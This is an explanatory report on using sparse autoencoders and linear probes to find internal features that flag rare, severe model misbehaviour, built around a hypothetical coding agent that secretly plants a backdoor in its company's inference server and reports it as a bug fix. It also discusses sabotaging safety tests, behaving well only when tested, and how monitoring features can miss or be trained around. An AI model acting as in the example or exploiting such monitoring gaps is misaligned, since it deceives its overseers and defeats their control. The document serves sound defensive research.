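# How to find interpretability features that fire only when a language model misbehaves badly

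## What a feature of high concern is, and why it is hard to find

A feature of high concern is a signal inside a language model that should appear so rarely in ordinary use that one appearance justifies stopping the session. The usual example is a signal for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, would like to use such signals as alarms on deployed models. These features are hard to find because the standard methods find features by processing large amounts of ordinary text, which should contain almost no instances of a model carrying out a harmful plan.

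Developers want internal alarms because they otherwise judge a model by its inputs and outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that such "black box" evaluations may miss some dangerous behaviour. For instance, a model that could tell a test from real use might behave well in every test. The paper also argues that even shallow descriptions of a model's internals, based only on correlation, could point to concerning computation.

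### Activations, features and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Today's models are mostly transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these layers as communicating through a "residual stream", which holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vector begins as the token's embedding, which represents the token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token, and most research on features uses activations from the residual stream.

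The individual numbers in that vector have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. They work from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. They also assume superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. When its value rises above zero at a token, researchers say it fires there.

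The simplest way to find a direction for a chosen concept is a linear probe. A researcher collects texts that show the concept and texts that do not, records the model's activations on both, and fits a vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

comes out high on the first group and low on the second. A still simpler recipe takes the average activation on the positive examples, subtracts the average on the negative ones, and uses the difference as $\mathbf{w}$. Either way, the researcher has to know the concept in advance and has to possess examples of it.

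### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or feature dictionary, is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each of a language model's activations from a few features out of a very large pool. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Their equations are a good guide to the method.

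Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation with $D$ numbers, scaled so that its squared length averages $D$ over the data, and let the dictionary have $F$ features. The encoder computes how strongly each feature $i$ fires:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The row $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is the pattern that feature $i$ responds to, $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ acts as its threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

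$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Here the column $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small on average over the training data:

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = R(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{x}), \qquad R(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2, \qquad S(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} d_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

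$R$ is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. $S$ is the sparsity penalty. Each feature that fires adds to it in proportion to the feature's strength, $f_i$, and the length of its decoder column, $d_i$. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Without $d_i$ in the penalty, the network could make $f_i$ tiny and the decoder column huge, which would give the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

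In a toy example with two dimensions, three features stand for cooking, French text and a harmful plan, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three vectors, every threshold $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is $-0.5$, the decoder offset is zero and $\lambda = 0.1$.

Suppose a token in a French recipe produces the activation $(2, 1)$. The cooking feature gets $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and the French feature gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The third feature gets $-1.2 - 0.8 - 0.5 = -2.5$, which ReLU sets to zero. The reconstruction is $(1.5, 0.5)$, the squared error is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, the penalty is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, and the loss on this token is 0.7.

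On a token where the model is pursuing a harmful plan, with activation $(-1.2, -1.6)$, only the third feature fires, at 1.5. The reconstruction is $(-0.9, -1.2)$ and the loss is $0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4$. Without the third feature, nothing would fire, the reconstruction would be $(0, 0)$ and the loss would be 4. The feature therefore lowers the loss on that token by 3.6. Feature dictionaries have gaps because training minimises the average loss over all tokens. If such a token turns up once in ten million, the feature lowers the average by only 0.00000036. If it never turns up, the feature doesn't lower the average at all, and nothing in training favours creating it.

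Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Nobody chooses the features' meanings in advance, so researchers work them out afterwards. They read the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, or have a language model read them and write a label, which is called automated interpretation, or autointerpretation. Since no one can check 34 million features by hand, Templeton and colleagues searched them by giving the model a text about the concept they wanted and looking at which features fired. When features for grammar and punctuation crowded the results, they used several such prompts, kept the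 features that fired on all of them, and removed those that also fired on contrasting prompts.

They also built linear probes for a few concepts by subtraction, using the same few examples they had used to find a feature. They could not interpret any of the probe directions from the texts that scored highest. In most cases, adding the direction to the model's activations did not change its behaviour as expected, even where using the dictionary feature did. They limited this conclusion to cases with very few examples, and it is little evidence about probes fitted on thousands. More importantly for rare misbehaviour, both methods need examples of the concept, since the probe requires labelled ones and the dictionary requires the concept to occur in its training data.

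### The 2024 safety-case sketch

The term "feature of high concern" comes from a thought experiment in Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in November 2024. Grosse follows the UK AI Safety Institute in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. ASL-4 was a level of dangerous capability that Anthropic anticipated in its Responsible Scaling Policy but had not yet defined. Grosse imagines a developer whose model may be able to cause a catastrophe and may also be able to sabotage the tests meant to show that it is safe. The developer fears that the model could act over many separate interactions to harm the organisation using it, hide its behaviour until deployment, or undermine the oversight procedures it takes part in.

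In the first of his three sketches, a hypothetical developer trains feature dictionaries on all layers of the model and lists many human concepts that bear on sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. The developer then searches for candidate features in two ways. The first is to label all the features with automated interpretation and keep those whose labels match the list. A weaker model that has not set off any of the sabotage evaluations does the labelling, because a model capable of sabotage might mislabel the features that would expose it. The second is to instruct the model to be misaligned, or perturb its activations to make it so, and note which features fire.

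People then examine the candidates by hand and sort them into two classes. A feature of moderate concern, such as deception, may fire in harmless settings, so a single firing means little, but frequent firing in a given context might indicate a problem. A feature of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, should fire so rarely in benign situations that a single firing justifies ending the session and, if the user agreement permits, logging it for analysis.

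In deployment, when a feature of moderate concern fires, the system highlights it to the user and, if the user has agreed, logs the context. When a feature of high concern fires, the system terminates the session. Researchers then study the transcript if they have permission. If a privacy agreement forbids that, the developer contacts the user to find a safe way forward. If features of high concern fire more than a handful of times, in internal or external use, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. If researchers catch the model attempting a plan that would have been extremely harmful, the developer stops using that model and closely related ones, and makes the finding public.

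Grosse describes the kill switch as a failsafe that the developer intends never to trigger. In Grosse's sketch, the developer never uses the features in training, so the kill switch can serve as an independent check. Training against the features could teach a model to avoid activating them while it continues to misbehave.

The scenario was never company policy. Grosse wrote that "nothing here constitutes a commitment or a plan", that all the evidence in the sketches was hypothetical, and that in his view none of the three fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. *Anthropic Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a forum post about the piece, also stressed that the piece did not speak for the organisation. Anthropic has since replaced the scaling policy that the scenario drew on. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new version, describes its basic design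 principle as flexibility, with the company able to change the contents at any time. The sketch is still a clear statement of what an internal alarm would have to do.

A later audit of SAE features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), gives reason to doubt the most drastic part of the design, the rule that ends sessions and retires models after a few firings. It advises developers never to let the raw firing of a feature, or its absence, trigger an automatic action. In one realistic configuration, developers who acted on the features that the audit had matched to a concept by correlation might have been acting on noise for 77% of them. The audit recommends using features only to route sessions to closer review, alongside filters on the model's output. This is a single audit, and the 77% may not hold in other configurations. Its advice still allows the weaker use described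 in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which people use a correlation only to decide where to look.

### Goldowsky-Dill's question

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, saw a gap in the sketch. In a post collected in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, he asked how the developer would find a feature of high concern. The rule for withdrawing the model implies that such a feature almost never fires on benign outputs. But dictionary learning generally learns only features that occur on some of its inputs, and automated interpretation needs texts on which the feature fires. Both methods therefore need examples that benign outputs almost never provide.

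The requirement is strict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model handles a million sessions a day for a hundred days, and take "a handful" to mean five. The feature may then fire in at most one benign session in 20 million, or once per 40 billion tokens if a session averages 2,000 tokens. A researcher who wanted a hundred firings from ordinary traffic would have to search at least two billion sessions. If the model behaved well throughout, all hundred would be false alarms, and the researcher would learn what wrongly triggers the feature but not how it responds to real misbehaviour.

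The examples therefore have to come from outside normal deployment, and Goldowsky-Dill listed several places to look:

- The developer could learn features on the base model, meaning the model before safety training, or on a version trained only to act as an agent, and hope that they carry over to the finished model.
- The developer could record the model's activations on transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. Fabien Roger had done this for linear probes meant to detect an attempted AI takeover, which he called coup probes.
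- The developer could prompt the model to behave badly. Goldowsky-Dill doubted that this would suffice, since a safe model should refuse to take catastrophic actions even under instruction. He wondered whether a developer that blocks jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, with a separate mechanism could switch that mechanism off for the purpose.
- The developer could perturb the model's activations until it behaves badly, for instance by steering, which means adding a vector to them. He could not see how one would learn a dictionary on a steered model and then apply it to the unsteered one, though he thought something of the kind plausible.

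Features of moderate concern are easier to find because harmless examples of the behavior exist. For instance, a model can acceptably lie while role-playing a shady car salesman or playing a party game such as Mafia. A deception feature learned from these examples might also fire when the model assures a user that sabotaged code is safe, although Goldowsky-Dill would want someone to test that experimentally.

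The reply to Grosse's post, written on behalf of the sketch, conceded that finding features of high concern was an open problem and that it was not obvious anyone would solve it. Perhaps no single feature indicates malign behaviour well enough, the reply added, and a rule over several features might do better. Such a rule could raise an alert when the feature for a harmful plan fires and the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character do not. That would help with a problem Grosse had already listed, that a harmful-intent feature tends to fire on fiction. Researchers would still need examples to find the harmful-plan feature and to see how the combination behaves when the plan is real.

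### On-policy and off-policy text

All the candidate answers work only if a feature found in an artificial setting responds to the same concept when the deployed model acts on its own. We call this "transfer". Goldowsky-Dill thought that researchers could gather enough evidence to consider transfer likely, but would struggle to become highly confident in it.

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe how far an example is from deployment. Text is on-policy when the model under study generated it in the setting under study, and off-policy when people or another model wrote it and the model under study only reads it or has to continue it. Researchers often record activations on off-policy text by teacher forcing, which means running the model over a fixed transcript as though the model had written it.

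There is evidence that a model computes different things when it reads text from elsewhere than when it writes the text itself. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models, which have been trained to act as assistants rather than just predict text, have much lower output entropy on text they generated themselves. This means they concentrate their predictions on fewer possible next tokens. Entropy rose when the experimenters inserted words into the model's output that departed from the topic it had been heading towards. The finding concerns outputs and does not measure any misbehaviour feature, but it suggests that a feature that seems to detect a harmful plan in a transcript from elsewhere might partly detect that the model did not write the transcript. That part of the feature's response would be missing when the model wrote the plan itself.

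### The running example: a backdoor in the inference server

Goldowsky-Dill suggested working through specific scenarios, such as a model trained on poisoned data that behaves badly in response to a trigger, or an overseer model that colludes with the model it monitors. This report uses a third scenario from his list throughout. A company uses a language model as a coding agent, whose work includes maintaining the company's inference server, the software that runs the model and returns its answers. The model has a hidden aim of its own. During a routine change, it deliberately adds a backdoor, a concealed way into the system, and describes the change as a bug fix. The stakes are high because whoever controls that server may also control the monitoring that runs on it.

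A published dictionary of features from Claude 3 Sonnet already includes one for backdoors, but it doesn't fire only when the model misbehaves. Templeton and colleagues found that it fires on discussions of backdoors, and also on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. When they forced it to a high value, the model wrote a backdoor that opened a network port and sent user input to it, with variable names such as "socket_backdoor". The feature therefore causally affects the behaviour, but it would be useless as an alarm on its own because it would go off whenever a student asked what a backdoor is. The audit in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found five similar cases, in which a feature passed strongly at either detecting a concept or producing it but scored exactly zero on the other use.

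Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. In the backdoor example, the feature has to fire when the model plants a backdoor on purpose and without permission. It must not fire when the model explains backdoors, reviews code that contains someone else's, leaves a security hole by mistake, or writes a thriller about a treacherous engineer. The table lists what each step of the work would have to supply.

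| Step | What it would have to supply for the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Getting the concept into the dictionary | Enough activations from deliberate sabotage of code for the autoencoder to give that intent a feature of its own, apart from "code" or "security" |
| Using written transcripts | Sessions by people or other models in which a coding agent hides a backdoor, each paired with a session in which the agent makes a similar change honestly |
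| Prompting or perturbing the model | Sessions in which the model under study writes the backdoor itself, after an instruction, a jailbreak or steering |
| Comparing two versions of the model | A copy that training has made prone to planting backdoors, and the original to set beside it |
| Starting from real incidents | Cases from training or internal use in which a model tampered with code or infrastructure that nobody had asked it to touch |
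| Testing the candidate | Evidence that the feature fires on deliberate planting, stays silent on the innocent cases, and plays a causal part in the act |
| Judging transfer to deployment | Evidence that the feature still fires when the deployed model plants the backdoor unprompted, in the middle of routine work |

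## Getting a rare concept into the feature dictionary

As the toy example showed, a feature for a rare concept barely lowers the average loss. An SAE also has a limited number of features, so a rare concept competes with common ones for a place. If feature $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens and removes $\Delta_i$ of loss on each of them, its gain over the whole training set is

$$G_i = p_i\,\Delta_i$$

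Suppose for simplicity that the features' gains don't affect one another. A dictionary with room for $F$ features then reaches its lowest loss by covering the $F$ concepts with the largest gains. A concept below that cut-off gets no feature, even if that feature would have worked well.

### A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens

In the earlier toy example, the harmful-plan feature removed 3.6 of loss on each token where it fired. If the model pursues a harmful plan on one token in a billion, the feature's gain is $10^{-9} \times 3.6 = 3.6 \times 10^{-9}$. A mundane feature for one date format, which fires once in 10,000 tokens and removes only 0.1 of loss each time, has a gain of $10^{-4} \times 0.1 = 10^{-5}$, nearly 2,800 times as large. To match it, the harmful-plan feature would have to remove 10,000 of loss each time it fired, but the loss on that token is only 4 without the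 feature.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how a feature's frequency affects whether a dictionary recovers it, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 features and counted how many of the original directions each one recovered.

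TopK, one of the four SAE designs in the comparison, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. When all directions occurred equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When the rates ranged from about 1 in 16 down to about 1 in 316,000, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. The reconstructions still explained about 71% of the variance, so a developer who checked only the reconstruction would not have noticed that most directions were missing. The other three designs also recovered almost nothing when the rates were equal, so rarity is not the only reason a feature can be missing. TopK gives clearer evidence of the effect of rarity because its recovery fell only when the rates became unequal.

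The amount of training data also matters. Korznikov and colleagues trained their dictionaries for real language models on 500 million tokens. If a concept appears on average once in a billion tokens, and its appearances are independent, a sample of that size has a 61% chance of containing no instance of it.

### How often a concept had to occur in Claude 3 Sonnet's data

Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects whether a dictionary has a feature for it, using the production model Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text resembling the dictionary's training data. To check for each feature, they gave the model a prompt naming the concept and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. The model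 then explained each of the five, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The researchers counted a feature as live if it fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The last two columns of the table are derived from the researchers' figures.

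| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Frequency that gave an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% | About 1 million | Slightly below once in 1 million tokens |
| About 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million | Slightly below once in 2.7 million tokens |
| About 34 million | 65% | About 12 million | Slightly below once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. Templeton and colleagues add that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. Going from 12 million live features to a billion, an 83-fold increase, would therefore take about 7,000 times as much compute, if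 the share of dead features stayed the same. The alarm described earlier could fire on benign text at most once in 40 billion tokens. If the concept were that rare in the training data, the dictionary would need about 40 billion live features.

A feature this rare would also look dead. If it fires once in a billion tokens, it has a 99% chance of not firing in a sample of ten million. Researchers who discard dead features, or reset them during training, would probably lose it. Most dead features presumably represent nothing, so a developer could not assume that a dead feature detects rare misbehavior.

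The rule comes from an experiment on the names of everyday things in one layer of one model, and three details affect how far it applies to misbehaviour. First, the dictionaries' training data closely resembled the model's pretraining data, so the experiment could not separate the effect of a concept's frequency in one from its frequency in the other. If a concept was rare in the model's training data, the model may not represent it cleanly, in which case a better dictionary would not help.

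A combination of features can also capture a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Similarly, features for code, secrecy and harm might together identify the backdoor in the inference server.

Text about sabotage is much more common than sabotage by the model. The Sonnet dictionaries had features for treacherous turns and for biding time while hiding one's strength, learned from text about those subjects.

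### Choosing the width, the model and the text

The most direct way to capture a rare concept is to use a wider dictionary, but some of the added features will be finer versions of concepts the dictionary already has. For instance, one San Francisco feature in the smallest Sonnet dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Some features for new concepts also appeared, such as a group about earthquakes. But even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them.

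*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) compared dictionaries of different sizes for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly. With the number of features firing per token held fixed, part of the error in the middle layers stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew. If that trend continues, making the dictionary larger will not remove that part of the error.

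The developer also has to choose which model's activations to train the dictionary on and which text to run through that model. Anthropic's safety-case sketch leaves both choices open. The developer could reuse a dictionary trained on the base model for every model derived from that base, but only if post-training doesn't change what the features mean. A dictionary trained on the post-trained model avoids that assumption, but the developer has to retrain or adapt it whenever the model changes.

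In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how the choice of training text affects a dictionary. DeepMind's first public dictionaries for its chat models were trained on the chat models' activations on pretraining text, formatted to look like user prompts. The researchers suspected that these dictionaries lacked features specific to conversation. They trained new ones from scratch on chat data, including responses the model had written, and fine-tuned the old ones on the same kind of data. Both methods made the dictionaries better at detecting harmful requests, by about the same amount.

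Randomly resetting some features before fine-tuning, in case all of them were already in use, made no clear difference. Neither did mixing in the prompts used to train the researchers' detectors, even when those prompts were repeated several times. The second result suggests that adding a few relevant examples to the training data may not be enough to create a harmful-plan feature, although the comparison was small and noisy. By default, the researchers recommend taking a dictionary trained on pretraining data and fine-tuning it on a modest amount of chat data. For the backdoor example, that chat data would need to include sessions in which the model sabotages code.

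### Specialised sparse autoencoders

Instead of trying to cover everything, a developer can train on text in which the target concept is common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed this idea into specialised SAEs. Their method has three steps, with an optional change to the last:

1. Collect a small seed set of texts about the target subject. For physics, the researchers used 9,200 tokens from scientific papers.
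2. Search a large corpus for similar text. In dense retrieval, a separate network turns each document into a vector that represents its meaning, and the search keeps the documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of the seed texts. For physics, this gave 13.9 million tokens.
3. Fine-tune an existing general SAE on the retrieved text, using the usual loss. The optional change is to replace the average loss with one that gives more weight to the tokens the SAE reconstructs worst.

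Suppose a corpus of 10 billion tokens contains ten instances of a concept, and retrieval selects 10 million tokens that include all ten. The concept's frequency rises from one in a billion to one in a million. By the rule from the Sonnet dictionaries, a dictionary with about a million live features would have roughly an even chance of covering the concept, though nobody has shown that the rule holds for fine-tuning. Retrieval also doesn't add examples, and ten may be too few to learn a feature from.

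The alternative loss in the third step is tilted empirical risk minimisation, or TERM. For a batch of $N$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_N$, a dictionary with weights $w$, and the ordinary SAE loss $L_w(z_i)$ on each token, it is

$$\tilde{L}(t; w) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,L_w(z_i)}\right)$$

As the tilt $t$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average of the losses in the batch, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss. In each update, a token's weight is $e^{tL_w(z_i)}$ divided by the sum of that quantity over the batch.

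Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens, of which 999 have a loss of 0.7, like the French recipe in the toy example, and one has a loss of 4 because the dictionary has no harmful-plan feature. Ordinary averaging gives that one token 0.1% of the weight. With $t = 1$ it gets about 2.6%, and with $t = 10$ it gets practically all of it, so the training objective strongly favors creating the missing feature.

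TERM can only do this when the batch contains the concept. The physics experiments used batches of 4,096 tokens, and a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear in about one of every 244,000 batches. A developer would therefore still need retrieval or another source of examples. A high tilt also gives weight to any token with a large error, even if it is unrelated to misbehaviour.

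### What the specialised dictionaries achieved

Muhamed and colleagues first compared specialised dictionaries for Gemma 2B with a general dictionary fine-tuned on the full web corpus. They replaced the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted physics text. With the same number of active features, the model predicted better when it used the specialised dictionaries, both on physics papers and on physics questions written in a different format.

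Dense retrieval worked better than keyword search, especially on the questions, which had a different format from the papers. Training repeatedly on the seed texts improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the questions, probably because the dictionary adapted to the papers' layout. A dictionary trained repeatedly on a handful of sabotage transcripts might likewise learn their format instead of the sabotage they have in common.

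To test whether the dictionary covered rare concepts, the researchers checked which words each feature makes the model more likely to produce. The specialised dictionary's features covered a larger share of the rare words in physics papers, and a higher tilt increased that share further. Tilt also made the features' written explanations better at predicting where the features fire. Without tilt, the specialised features were no easier to explain than the general ones.

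The most detailed numbers come from a test on short biographies. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the features that carried gender and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. The table gives its accuracy on the group it classified worst, out of the four combinations of gender and profession. This accuracy was 24.4% before any correction, and a classifier trained on balanced data reached 91.9%. For the last two rows, they cut the general dictionary to an eighth of its width to imitate one with many features missing.

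| Dictionary | General | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Full width | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full width, with the classifier retrained afterwards | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One eighth of the width | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One eighth of the width, with the classifier retrained afterwards | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The specialised dictionary helped greatly when the general one lacked features. With the full dictionary, retraining the classifier removed almost all of the advantage. The general dictionary had no extra fine-tuning, so the additional training may explain some of the difference. The researchers also chose how many features to remove by using labels from the balanced data, which a developer looking for an unknown concept would not have. The test also involved gender and profession, neither of which is a rare concept.

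Muhamed and colleagues suggest detecting deception as a possible use, but their experiments covered physics, toxic text, biographies and children's stories. For the inference server, a search that starts from a few sabotage transcripts would mostly return articles about backdoors, security reports and malicious code. A dictionary trained on these might separate kinds of backdoor very well but still have no feature for the model deliberately planting one. The seed texts and the search corpus would both need to contain deliberate sabotage by an agent.

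The researchers found that tilt produces features that fire more broadly and catch more instances of rare concepts, but allow less precise control. Broader firing is a further problem for an alarm, because a feature of high concern also has to stay inactive on almost all benign text. A dictionary trained with tilt might therefore be more useful for finding candidate features than for triggering the kill switch.

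### A check for missing features

Anthropic's safety-case sketch proposes a way to check whether a dictionary lacks an important feature, using deliberate data poisoning as a test case. The poisoned training data plants a backdoor in the model itself, meaning a hidden rule that makes it misbehave in a particular context. In the running example, by contrast, the model puts a backdoor into a company's software.

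The check compares two numbers. Let $n_b$ be the number of pretraining examples an attacker needs to plant such a rule reliably, and let $n_f$ be the number of times the dictionary has to see a concept to learn a feature for it. If the developer trains the dictionary on a random share $q$ of the pretraining data, it will see about $q\,n_b$ of the attacker's examples. The developer therefore needs

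$$q\,n_b \geq n_f$$

with some margin for chance. The sketch assumes that misalignment that arises by accident needs more examples than a backdoor that someone designed. If so, a dictionary trained on enough data to catch the designed backdoor would have seen enough to catch the accidental kind as well.

The sketch gives no values for $n_b$ or $n_f$, but invented ones show how the check works. If $n_b = 500$ and $n_f = 50$, a tenth of the data would contain 50 of the attacker's examples on average, and often fewer. Training on 14% of the data would raise the average to 70, and the count would fall below 50 less than 1% of the time. If $n_f = 5{,}000$, even the whole pretraining set would contain only a tenth of the examples needed. The developer could not repeat the poisoned examples to make up the shortfall, because the developer doesn't know which ones they are.

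Even with enough data, the dictionary may be too small to include the feature. If a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains 500 poisoned examples and the concept appears on one token in each, the concept occurs once in 20 billion tokens. The dictionary would then need about 20 billion live features, according to the rule from the Sonnet dictionaries. Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment might show a need for an unreasonable number of samples or features, and it describes missing features as hard to deal with, particularly for backdoors that come from poisoned data.

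The assumption about accidental misalignment may also be wrong. A model could acquire a hidden aim during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for completing tasks. The pretraining data might then contain no examples of the aim, and counting them would not show whether the dictionary has learned it. The check is most convincing for the threat it was designed for, in which an attacker adds documents to the pretraining data.

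### What the reconstruction error can reveal

When a dictionary lacks a concept, the part of the activation that represents the concept ends up in the reconstruction error. In the toy example, the harmful-plan token had a squared error of 4 without its feature, while the French recipe had an error of 0.5. A developer could therefore look for tokens with unusually large errors, even without knowing which concept is missing.

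Smith and colleagues found evidence that the error contains information about harmful requests. They trained one linear probe to detect these requests from a model's original activations and another to detect them from SAE reconstructions. On new examples of the kinds of request used in training, the second probe did worse by less than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. On unfamiliar kinds, it did worse by 0.048 with the original dictionary and by 0.039 with one fine-tuned on chat data. The reconstructions had left out information that helped the probe recognise harmful intent in new settings.

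But a large error usually has an ordinary cause. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation typically explained 70% to 95% of the variation in error size across tokens. Some kinds of text are regularly hard to reconstruct, so an alarm based on large errors alone would mostly flag those. A developer could instead predict the normal error for each activation and look for errors well above the prediction. This might separate an unfamiliar concept from text that is just hard to reconstruct, but Engels and colleagues did not test it on misbehaviour.

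Engels and colleagues also split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation could predict and a remainder. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains features the smaller dictionaries had not learned. The researchers then trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its features scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. A search for missing features should therefore start with the predictable part. One option is to keep the general dictionary fixed and train a small second dictionary on what the first fails to reconstruct, using text rich in the target concept.

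As Muhamed and colleagues note, the error alone does not distinguish one kind of rare feature from another. A large error in a session about the inference server could come from a hidden plan, an obscure programming language or a badly garbled log file. The developer would have to read the session to find out which, so a large error is a reason to read a session but not to end it automatically.

### Whether a dictionary is needed at all

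All of these methods are meant to get a feature without labelling examples. If the developer already has labelled examples, a linear probe is much simpler, and Smith and colleagues found that it was also better than dictionary features at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The user's intent is a different target from the model's own, but it is also an abstract concept that a model has to infer from context.

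The researchers trained the probes on about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections. Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The researchers also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

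The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on new prompts of the familiar kind and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. A probe that combined about 20 SAE features fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the ordinary probe. These results contradicted the researchers' expectation that a few interpretable features would generalise better because they would ignore accidental patterns in the data. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

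The researchers could not tell why the SAEs lost. Harmful intent may be a blend of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single feature for it. Or the model may have a simple representation of it that the dictionary missed. The same uncertainty applies to a harmful plan. The test also can't show whether a detector is accurate enough for a kill switch, because 3,850 examples are too few to measure an FPR of one in 20 million sessions, and a near-perfect AUROC doesn't establish an FPR that low.

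The main argument for a dictionary is that it doesn't need labels, so it may turn up features that nobody expected. During the comparison, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected the data before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE too. They note that other researchers had found such faults by reading the texts on which a linear probe scores highest, so a dictionary may not be essential even for finding faults in the data.

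For the inference server, the choice between a probe and a dictionary depends on what data the company has. If it can produce a few thousand sessions in which an agent plants a backdoor, and matching honest sessions, it can fit a probe to them. If it instead has a year of internal transcripts that may contain unnoticed sabotage, it has no known examples to label. A dictionary trained on those transcripts could still reveal a suspicious feature, provided the sabotage occurred often enough for the dictionary to learn it. The evidence is mixed for a company with only a handful of labelled examples, since the probes that Templeton and colleagues built from a few examples worked less well than dictionary features.

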